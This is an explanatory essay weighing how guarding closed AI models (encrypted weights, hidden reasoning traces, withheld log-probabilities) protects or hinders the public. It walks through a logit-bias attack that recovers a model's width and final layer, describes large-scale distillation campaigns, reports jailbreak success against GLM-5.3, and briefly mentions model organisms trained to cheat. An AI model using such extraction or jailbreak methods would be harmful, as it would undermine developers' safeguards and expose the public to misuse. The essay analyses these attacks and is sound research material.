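# When protecting a developer's AI model conflicts with protecting the public

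## What is being protected, from whom and for whom

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them, but keep the models themselves on computers they control. Models sold this way are called closed, in contrast to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A closed model is expensive to make but cheap to copy, and some models could help a criminal or a hostile state do serious damage. Developers therefore encrypt the files, withhold part of what the model produces, check who their customers are and forbid certain kinds of probing. These measures also limit how much customers, researchers and regulators can learn about a system they rely on or supervise. Guarding the model can protect these people, but it can also make it harder for them to notice when something is wrong with it.

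### How developers build and sell a closed model

The developer first collects and cleans data, such as text and images. It then feeds the data to a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of different strengths. When the network makes a wrong prediction, a training algorithm slightly adjusts these strengths. The numbers that record them are the model's weights. A toy model that estimates a flat's rent from its floor area might need only one weight, such as 20 if each square metre adds 20 euros. A large language model has billions of weights, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months. In the next stage, post-training, the developer uses selected examples and rewards to make the model useful and to train it to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with a weapon.

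The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most of the value of that investment is in the weights. For many providers the weights are the entire product, according to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve customers, and a competitor who obtained them could run or adapt the model at almost no extra cost. The weights often contain the model's safeguards too. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, a thief could remove these and pass on an unrestricted version, so a theft concerns the public as well as the owner.

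Customers never receive the weights. They send requests through an API, an interface to the model on the developer's servers, and get text back. An insurer might send in each claim letter with an instruction to summarise it in two sentences, and show the summary to its staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a range of arrangements, from apps such as the image generator Midjourney, to APIs, to APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), to the publication of everything. The choice also affects users' privacy. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) observes that with a closed API the developer keeps control but users must expose their private data to the service, while with downloadable weights users can keep their data on their own machines but the developer gives up control.

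### What the API gives out and what stays inside

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" only three tokens were possible, with logits of 5 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon" and 1 for "Nice". The software converts these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each one and dividing each result by their sum. "Paris" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹), or about 94 per cent. The natural logarithm of that probability, about −0.07, is its log-probability. A customer who sees only the word "Paris" cannot tell whether it was far more likely than "Lyon" or only slightly more likely.

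Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between reading a request and producing the logits. Unlike the weights, they are different for every request. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, have put activations to practical use. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes probes, small classifiers that read the activations to estimate how often a model makes things up. It also describes steering vectors, which an evaluator adds to the activations to push the model towards, say, more cautious answers, before measuring the change. An evaluator with black-box access can use neither method, because they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access shows them some internals, while white-box access shows them all of the internals and lets them fine-tune the model.

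Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a trace answered "sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in its trace, then answered "coffee bean". Anyone who saw only the final answer would not know which alternatives the model had rejected.

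Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, design or abilities by querying it, which can be done through an API. *JudgeStealer* (2026) separates attacks that imitate a model's behaviour from attacks that recover its parts. Model Leeching, an imitation attack, trained a smaller local model to match ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on a particular task. Another attack recovers the complete layer that converts activations into logits. An attacker can imitate a model without breaking in. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes attacks that begin with authorised access and use only inputs and outputs.

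The usual method of imitation is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's owner forbids it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the prompts it describes tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which a real analyst might well ask for. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume and repetition, as coordinated accounts sent variations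 on one prompt tens of thousands of times. A restriction that acts on single requests will therefore also affect honest customers who ask for the same thing.

### Who gains from which goal

A developer guards its model against very different threats. Intruders or disloyal employees may want the weights, and paying customers may want to copy the model or use it for fraud. Outsiders who mean no harm, such as evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities, also pose a risk because their access creates another way for secrets to leak. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI even covers a model that copies itself out of its owner's control.

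*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to keep private: weights, architecture, training methods, datasets, the exact model version on offer, the procedure for producing answers and the details of the safety measures. The reasons vary from item to item. Publishing how a safeguard works can help people get round it, so keeping it secret may protect the public. Keeping a dataset private can protect the people whose personal information it contains, but Bucknall and colleagues add that it can also shield the developer from copyright claims.

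Computer security has an older method for separating such mixtures. Pfitzmann (2006), in *Multilateral Security*, proposed that each party to a system state its own protection goals, and that the parties then identify conflicts and negotiate compromises. Spalka, Cremers and Winandy (2005), in *Multilateral Security Considerations for Adaptive Mobile Applications*, had already tried this on phone software, with a table showing who needed and who objected to each of twelve requirements. They marked only one as a definite conflict, the user's wish to buy software without revealing the purchase, and suggested a payment intermediary as a possible solution. The table below does something similar for closed AI models. "Third parties" are people who neither sell nor use the model but may be harmed by it, such as the target of a scam.

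| Goal | Developer | Users | Third parties | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights from theft | Keeps a product that was costly to make | Little direct gain | Fewer models in circulation without safeguards | Hostile states do not get the model |
| Stop copying through the API | Competitors cannot imitate the model cheaply | Little direct gain, perhaps fewer cheap alternatives | Fewer copies with weak safeguards | Keeps a technological lead |
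| Keep design secrets | Keeps methods that competitors would adopt | Usually none | Some, if the secret is how a safeguard works | Some, if the methods give the country a lead |
| Prevent misuse | Avoids blame and lost trust | Some, since users can be victims too | The main gain: less fraud and fewer attacks | Public security |
| Protect users' data | Keeps customers and obeys privacy law | The main gain | Privacy for people whom users write about | Can use the model for confidential work |
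| Let outsiders detect faults | Hears of faults that its own staff missed | Can avoid or correct bad answers | Someone may catch a fault before it hurts them | Can check developers' claims and enforce the law |

The entries on who stands to gain do not carry equal weight. On copying through the API, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) raises the concern that companies have released distilled models without safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Third parties would gain if the defences work, though the claim comes from a company with an obvious commercial interest in it. A joint advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), presents distillation by Chinese companies as a threat to American technological leadership. A government can care a great deal about that while a user in Brazil, who might like a cheaper model, does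 not, so a gain for the state is weak evidence of a gain for the public.

The public-interest case for protection is weakest for design secrets. The law protects many of them as trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable, not generally known and kept secret by reasonable measures. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that private firms now do work that governments used to do, and use trade secrecy to avoid the openness people expect of governments; people with a grievance have failed to get access to the source code used to govern them.

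### When a measure conflicts with public protection

A developer's goal and a public goal can be related in three ways. They coincide when the same measure serves both. They are independent when the developer can reach its goal without making the public safer or less safe. For example, if an engineer finds a faster way to compute exactly the same answers and the company keeps it secret, competitors pay more for computing and nobody else is affected. The goals conflict when a measure serves the developer but harms the public.

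Bucknall and colleagues formalize the conflict between a model's owner and an evaluator. In their account, a privacy problem exists whenever the set of things the owner wants to keep private from the evaluator overlaps with the set of things the evaluator needs from the owner. Activations are an obvious candidate for this overlap. The problem becomes mutual when the owner also needs something the evaluator wants to hide, such as the test questions, which lose their value if they end up in the training data.

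This definition covers only two parties, but customers and bystanders have a stake too. It also treats all needed information alike, though some secrets affect customers and bystanders far more than others do. Under a broader and more useful test, a measure conflicts with public protection when it deprives someone outside the company of a way to find or avoid harm.

In this test, "takes" has to include withholding what the developer could provide if it had no fear of copying, because outsiders never had the activations of most closed models. "A means" has to be something that would really help. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites Joshua Kroll and others, who argue that disclosing source code is only a partial remedy because machine-learning systems are complex and keep changing. If so, withholding the code still deprives outsiders of something, but of less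 than it seems. The test applies to measures rather than goals, because a developer can usually pursue one goal in several ways, some of them harmless to outsiders. A measure that creates a conflict is not necessarily wrong, since it may prevent a greater harm elsewhere, and then someone has to weigh that harm against the harm to outsiders.

Encrypting the weights on disk protects the developer's model without taking anything from customers or auditors. An intruder who copies the file cannot read it without the key, while the developer's own machines decrypt it to run the model, so the API returns the same answers as before. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them from theft, and that the Code of Practice includes encryption among the expected measures. Preventing theft also protects the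 public when the model could do damage without its safeguards, but only the owner's money is at stake when the model is too weak to hurt anybody.

Hiding the reasoning trace from customers, by contrast, is a conflict under the test. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) calls the trace "protected reasoning" because it can help others reproduce the model's abilities, and describes a campaign to extract it. Hiding the trace may also keep poorly guarded copies off the market. But if a customer asks for a comparison of two contracts, the trace might show that the model failed to open the second file and guessed at its contents, while the answer reads smoothly and doesn't mention this. Without the trace, the customer has lost a way to catch the error, and the developer's staff being able to read the trace does not help. The size of the loss depends on how faithfully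 traces record what led to the answer.

An auditor who is refused activations is worse off than that customer, who can at least reread the contracts. Probes and steering need activations, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access still depends on the developer's discretion and is often limited to the black-box API. Refusal therefore also creates a conflict between protecting the model and protecting the public. The developer's worry is still reasonable. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations, together with gradients (which measure how sensitive the output is to each internal number), make it easier to reverse engineer a model, possibly including its weights. The paper adds that developers can reduce the risk by having evaluators work on site or through an API that keeps the parameters on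 the developer's servers, but a developer that refuses outright uses neither option.

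## How far guarding the model also guards the public

A developer that refuses an auditor the activations, or a customer the reasoning trace, can argue that tight access keeps the model away from people who would misuse it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A stolen or copied model has dangerous abilities.
2. The copy lacks the original's safeguards.
3. Protective measures make theft and copying rarer or less complete.
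4. The harm they prevent is greater than the harm they do to customers, researchers and other outsiders.

All four conditions have to be true. If a copy were as well guarded as the original, for example, the public would gain little from a developer preventing it. Tests of models whose makers are accused of copying already provide evidence about those models' abilities and safeguards. Judging whether protection works, and whether it justifies what outsiders lose, requires measurements of each defence. Anthropic, for example, estimates that its new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99 per cent. But a rival that gets less from Claude may turn to another company's model, and the estimate doesn't include any loss to honest customers.

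Theft and distillation need separate treatment, because only a thief ends up with the model itself.

### What a thief can do that a customer cannot

Suppose a customer asks a closed model for working code to break into a hospital's network. The model may refuse. If it doesn't, a classifier (a separate program that checks for signs of misuse) may block the answer. The company can also ban the account, fix the weakness that let the request through, or withdraw the model. None of this stops a thief who runs the stolen weights on their own computers, because nobody else sees the requests and the thief can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it no longer refuses.

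The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the same loss of control when a company publishes a model's weights. The developer's ability to detect misuse, improve the safeguards and control who has access is "lost permanently". Fewer people have access to a stolen model than to a published one, at least until the thief sells or publishes it. Running a large model also takes a lot of specialised hardware, which is more of an obstacle for a lone criminal than for a state.

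A thief might also get models that no customer could buy. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, lists several kinds that companies keep for internal use. "Helpful-only" models lack the built-in safeguards, and staff use them in safety tests. Researchers train "model organisms" to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tasks, so that they can study the behaviour. Other versions have extra training in fields such as hacking. A state trying to catch up in AI also has a reason to go after unreleased models, because by the time a model is on sale, its developer has often moved on to a better one (AI Frontiers, *The Hidden AI Frontier*, 2025).

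When a model is stolen, then, the premise about safeguards is almost certainly true, and the premise about abilities is true whenever the original model is dangerous. Some models are dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that these defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief could have used it to look for the same flaws in order to exploit them.

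It is less clear how much a thief would add to existing dangers. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers can already find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models, and the security firm Aisle claims that its own tools beat Mythos in several tests. Skilled attackers might therefore gain less from a stolen Mythos than the number of vulnerabilities it finds suggests, though unskilled attackers would gain more because the model can do the work for them.

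### How well companies guard the weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for frontier AI, each defined by the attackers a company could withstand. A company at SL1 can keep out hobbyists, and one at SL2 can keep out most professionals who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading "cyber-capable institutions", a group that includes the intelligence services of major powers. At SL5, a company could plausibly claim to stop most of the top-priority operations of the best of these institutions. AI Frontiers compares the measures needed for SL5 to the protection of nuclear weapons.

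Google stated in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which would leave them vulnerable to attack by a determined state. Some have adopted individual measures that go part of the way to SL4. Anthropic's include binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only programs the company has approved, and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Because model weights are very large files, these limits would slow a theft and give the company more time to notice it. However, Anthropic enforces the limits in the network, while SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

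Companies have also made simpler mistakes. In March 2026 a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access Anthropic had given a contractor. AI Frontiers recounts older cases, such as a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal communications and a 2025 leak in which a US government employee exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. As reported, none of these incidents gave anyone a copy of the weights. They are evidence that theft is possible, but provide little evidence of what a successful thief would do.

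The developer and the public both want to prevent theft, but the public may want more protection than a developer would choose to pay for on its own. A company whose weights are stolen loses an advantage over competitors, while strangers bear most of the damage from any attacks that follow. AI Frontiers argues that SL5 would be too expensive for any single company, and that isolated networks would slow down research and put off recruits. Some of the work, such as fixing bugs in widely used free software, would also benefit competitors who paid nothing. However, an isolated network has a drawback for outsiders too, since it makes it harder to give an external evaluator remote access.

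### What companies have disclosed about distillation

Developers have to infer who is behind distillation because there is no break-in to discover. In February 2026, Anthropic reported tracing 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax through internet addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

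The numbers had grown a great deal by September. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories, including the three it had named in February. The table gives the number of exchanges Anthropic attributes to each.

| Laboratory | February 2026 account | September 2026 account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
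| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count; ran a service reselling access to US models through a shell company |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |

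These counts differ from the number of training examples. Zhipu used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if its Kimi model had written them. It kept at least some of these exchanges for training.

Those customers also have a privacy complaint, separate from any concern about weapons or hacking. Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi had sent it conversations containing names, email addresses and company data. One engineer who thought they were using Kimi had revealed live credentials from several large Chinese companies. Blocking this traffic protects the people whose data is in it, no matter how capable or well guarded the student model is.

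In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much smaller campaign. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit a pattern of extraction. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. The users had accessed the model's hidden reasoning by moving encrypted text from one conversation to another. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company gave no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

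The US government has made broader accusations. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the joint advisory of 8 September, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry rejected the accusations as lacking factual and legal grounds and described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. The second point is true, and Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate training method. Anthropic objects to distillation without permission and to the use of false identities.

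### Whether distilled models are dangerous

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a useful test case because its maker faces a detailed accusation and outsiders have tested the model. In October Anthropic used Zhipu as its example of a company that had distilled the cyber abilities of leading US models. Anthropic had reported in September that, before the release of GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking exercises, collected solutions from another US company's top model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. It said the researchers had first tried Claude Fable, a newer model, but its safeguards against hacking requests also hindered copying by spoiling the results, so they switched to models they considered less well guarded.

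GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

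Other models from the accused companies also do well. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), rated the cyber abilities of the previous version, GLM-5.2, as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. It later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 stronger still, scoring 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack.

These results cast doubt on the White House's claim, in an April 2026 memorandum, that distilled models only appear to match the originals, and only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cyber abilities of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. The disagreement matters for the safety argument because an inferior copy is also less dangerous, so a government that plays down what the copies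 can do gives the public less reason to fear them.

A capable model from an accused company doesn't show that its abilities came from distillation. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubts that distillation is decisive. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to Anthropic's February post, he calls the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he puts the total for Moonshot and MiniMax at 150 to 400 billion tokens, a substantial amount given that a comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. But researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, so a large dataset doesn't guarantee an improvement.

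Lambert also points to the growing importance of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A laboratory cannot use Claude's answers in place of the student model's own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power. Lambert finds Anthropic's concern fair but would not call distillation a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories achieve in post-training.

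The later disclosures weaken his point about quantity. Using his own assumption about tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, although Alibaba need not have trained on all of them. His point about reinforcement learning holds up better, but a teacher model can still help indirectly with that kind of training. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to develop training environments, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and judge its models' outputs. Anthropic also reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contain little about either subject, because it picks up general reasoning. Only Zhipu could determine how much distillation added to GLM-5.3, by retraining it without the American data. These limits on distillation don't apply to theft, since stolen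 weights already contain everything that the developer's reinforcement learning produced.

### Whether distilled models lack safeguards

In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got round GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but the difference is very large.

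GLM-5.2 does have some safeguards. When CAISI tested it for hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, none of the publicly available attacks succeeded. The model probably resists hijacking better than other open-weight models, though it did worse than the closed American models in the comparison. Resistance to hijacking protects the person using the model, but not anyone that person decides to attack.

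Distillation is also not the main reason that safeguards are missing. A student doesn't inherit the teacher's classifiers or account bans, but its owner can build new ones. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. It then published them under the MIT licence, a software licence with very few conditions, after which anyone could remove any remaining safeguards. If Zhipu had built an equally capable model without Claude and released it the same way, the danger would have been the same. Anthropic's wording in October is consistent with this, since it objects to how companies have released distilled models "in practice".

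The safety case against distillation rests largely on delay. If copying brings a poorly guarded model to market some months earlier, preventing it gives defenders those months to find and repair flaws, much as the limited release of Mythos Preview did. That delay has some value, but less than the argument seems to promise when it treats distillation and theft alike. Unlike distillation, theft can give someone the best model immediately, including versions the developer never meant to release.

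### Commercial interest, open models and national security

The companies that warn about distillation compete with the companies they accuse. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the US investigation, and that American technology companies disagree about the issue. Most of the evidence is in usage records that only the accusers hold, so outsiders must take the attributions largely on trust. Distillers are also paying customers, so turning them away is some evidence of sincerity. Xu Chao (许超), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article on the October announcement, reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue, covering trillions of tokens, by doing so. But a company might also give up some sales now to avoid a stronger competitor later.

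Developers have just as strong a commercial interest in preventing theft, but the safety argument about theft doesn't depend on believing an accusation. Anyone can work out what a person could do with a model's weights, and RAND, which sells no AI models, based its security levels on that.

Slowing distillation also hurts people who benefit from the resulting models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 costs roughly half as much to run as comparable American models, which helps small businesses as well as criminals. AISI adds that the provider of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw it once people depend on it, and that some safety research requires access to weights. Independent researchers can read the activations of GLM-5.3, for example, but usually not those of Claude. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's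 cyber abilities can help defenders too. These benefits are a weak argument against preventing theft, because a criminal gang or an intelligence service has no reason to share what it stole with researchers.

National security raises a further difficulty. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. In February Anthropic said that distillation undermines US restrictions on chip exports, which the company supports. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites a study of over 9,000 procurement requests from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. The study found the military seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models, in areas such as surveillance and targeting, which gives the people it watches or targets good reason to care about distillation.

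But the same language can also cover a company that copies an American coding assistant to sell a cheaper one. To separate the two cases, imagine that the copier is in California. If it released a model that helps hackers and has weak safeguards, the danger to the public would remain. The worry about America's technological lead would disappear, and the rest would be a dispute between competitors over terms of service. Lambert notes that such terms have long banned the use of outputs to build competing models, that American academics used to worry about them, and that no company has acted against the smaller developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, also distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. An owner can reasonably insist on permission, but training a model without it does not by itself make the model more dangerous.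 Stolen weights leave less room for this confusion, because a foreign intelligence service that takes them is committing espionage, whatever it later does with the model.

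## Withholding probabilities and explanations

A developer can also make copying harder by giving customers less information with each answer. Many APIs used to return log-probabilities along with the text, and some let customers adjust the logits. In 2024 two teams of researchers showed that these numbers can be used to work out part of a model's design. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now return few of them or none. This also makes it harder for honest customers to check a model's confidence in an answer, or whether it was the model they had paid for.

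### How scores reveal a model's width

A language model condenses the text so far into a hidden vector, a list of h activations, where h is the model's width. It computes all its logits from this vector. The final layer is a fixed table of weights, W, with one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each number in the hidden vector by the matching number in the token's row and adds up the products. Some LLaMA models compute 32,000 logits from only 4,096 activations, so the logits cannot vary independently of one another.

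For example, a tiny model might have a width of 2 and four tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). An outsider who sends it four prompts sees only the right-hand column below.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| Second | (1, 3) | 1, 3, 4, −2 |
| Third | (3, 4) | 3, 4, 7, −1 |
| Fourth | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 5 |

The third response is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is three times the first minus the second. Any further response will also be a combination of the first two, because the model computes every response from only two numbers. The rank of a set of responses is the size of the largest group in which none is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the model's width. For a model of width h, n responses written as columns form a matrix Q = WH, where the columns of H are the hidden vectors.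 H has only h rows, so the rank of Q cannot exceed h, and it equals h if W and H both have rank h. All the logits therefore lie in an h-dimensional subspace, which for the tiny model is a plane.

Computers round numbers, so a real response is never an exact combination of earlier ones. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) therefore calculated singular values, which measure how much the responses vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model, the number of sizeable singular values grew with every query up to 2,048, the model's true width, and then stopped.

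### What the attack recovered and how companies responded

No commercial API that the team knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a number, the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to keep a word out of the text. A large enough bias pushes any token into the top five. Suppose "Paris" has a logit of 5 and "Nice" a logit of 1. A bias of 10 raises "Nice" to 11. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each, so the log-probability of "Nice" is then 6 higher than that of "Paris". Subtracting the bias shows that "Nice" was originally 4 below "Paris". Each query can compare four tokens with "Paris" this way.

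With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. Finding the width of the oldest, ada, cost $1, and recovering its whole final layer cost $4. Finding the width of one version of gpt-3.5-turbo cost $800. The team estimated that recovering its final layer would cost $8,000 but did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish those of the gpt-3.5-turbo models.

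An attacker who has only the final layer cannot run the model, because they lack the layers that produce the hidden vector. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond the final layer and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. The width gives a rough idea of the number of parameters, which a competitor might like to know. But design details like these do not help anyone build a weapon, so the public gains little when a company keeps them secret.

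OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the team warned them. OpenAI's API, for example, began to report log-probabilities from before any bias was applied, which defeats the subtraction. Hiding log-probabilities altogether is a less precise remedy. An attacker who can still set logit biases can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it, and so work out the token's logit from the text alone. The best version of this attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

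Removing logit bias would stop both versions of the attack, but some customers use it to control what a model writes. A developer could instead widen the final layer with small random components, so that an attacker measures the wrong width. In one demonstration, GPT-2 Small appeared to be 1,024 wide instead of 768. Customers would hardly notice, but this defense would also mislead anyone who tracked the width to detect changes to the model.

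### Checking which model answers

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, discovered the same leak at about the same time and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. The singular values from nearly 6,000 responses dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. The team guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty responses would raise the measurement.

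Finlayson and colleagues thought providers should consider leaving the leak open. Two models almost never share an output subspace, so the subspace can identify the model that produced a response. Suppose a tiny model's third logit always equals the sum of the first two. If a customer one day receives the logits 2, 1, 5, 1, a different final layer must have produced them. The researchers tested the idea on saved stages of Pythia's training and found that a response fitted only the stage that had produced it, not the stages just before and after.

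The signature can also indicate what kind of change a provider has made. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. A new subspace suggests full retraining. A customer could learn this without learning the weights, but would not learn whether the new version was better or worse. A provider that passes off someone else's model as its own could also fine-tune it slightly to change the signature.

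Customers have reason to check which model they are getting. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's. More often, a provider would substitute a model to save money, using a smaller one or a quantised one, which stores each weight with fewer digits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, warn that even such small changes might affect a model's safety or introduce biases. A hospital could unknowingly rely on a different model from the one it tested.

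They tried several ways of detecting a substitute from its text alone:

- A classifier trained to recognise a model's style could not tell quantised models from the originals and scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Earlier work had reached about 98 per cent on models from different families.
- Asking a model who it was revealed at most its family and developer. A hidden instruction to claim to be LLaMA usually defeated the question.
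- A statistical comparison of many responses caught some substitutes. When the provider used the quantised model for only a fifth of requests, however, the test did no better than chance.
- Benchmark scores hardly moved. Llama 3 70B got 78.2 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and its quantised version got 77.8 per cent.

Log-probabilities gave a much stronger signal, because even a small change to the weights shifts them. However, different hardware and software also cause small shifts, and a dishonest provider could send suspected auditors to the real model. The check also requires a reference copy of the model. An auditor can download Llama and compare it with what a hosting company serves, but only Anthropic has a copy of Claude. For closed models, log-probabilities therefore mainly help customers notice a change over time.

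Text-only tests have improved since. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for quantised, fine-tuned and replaced models. Honest companies also run the same model with different settings, so *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual responses that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 honest services. When a tenth of the responses came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. However, the services ran Qwen and Gemma models, so the results provide little evidence about closed models.

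Substitution mid-conversation is harder to catch. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) shows that a substitute can pick up the first model's identity from the earlier messages, and warns that an intermediary could exploit this by switching models late.

### What the main APIs return now

The table compares the log-probabilities that Cai and colleagues found on offer in March 2025 with the companies' current practice.

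| Company | March 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Top 20 tokens | None from GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol; other GPT-6 models only with reasoning switched off |
| Google (Vertex AI) | Top 5 tokens | None from Gemini 3 models |
| Anthropic | None | None |

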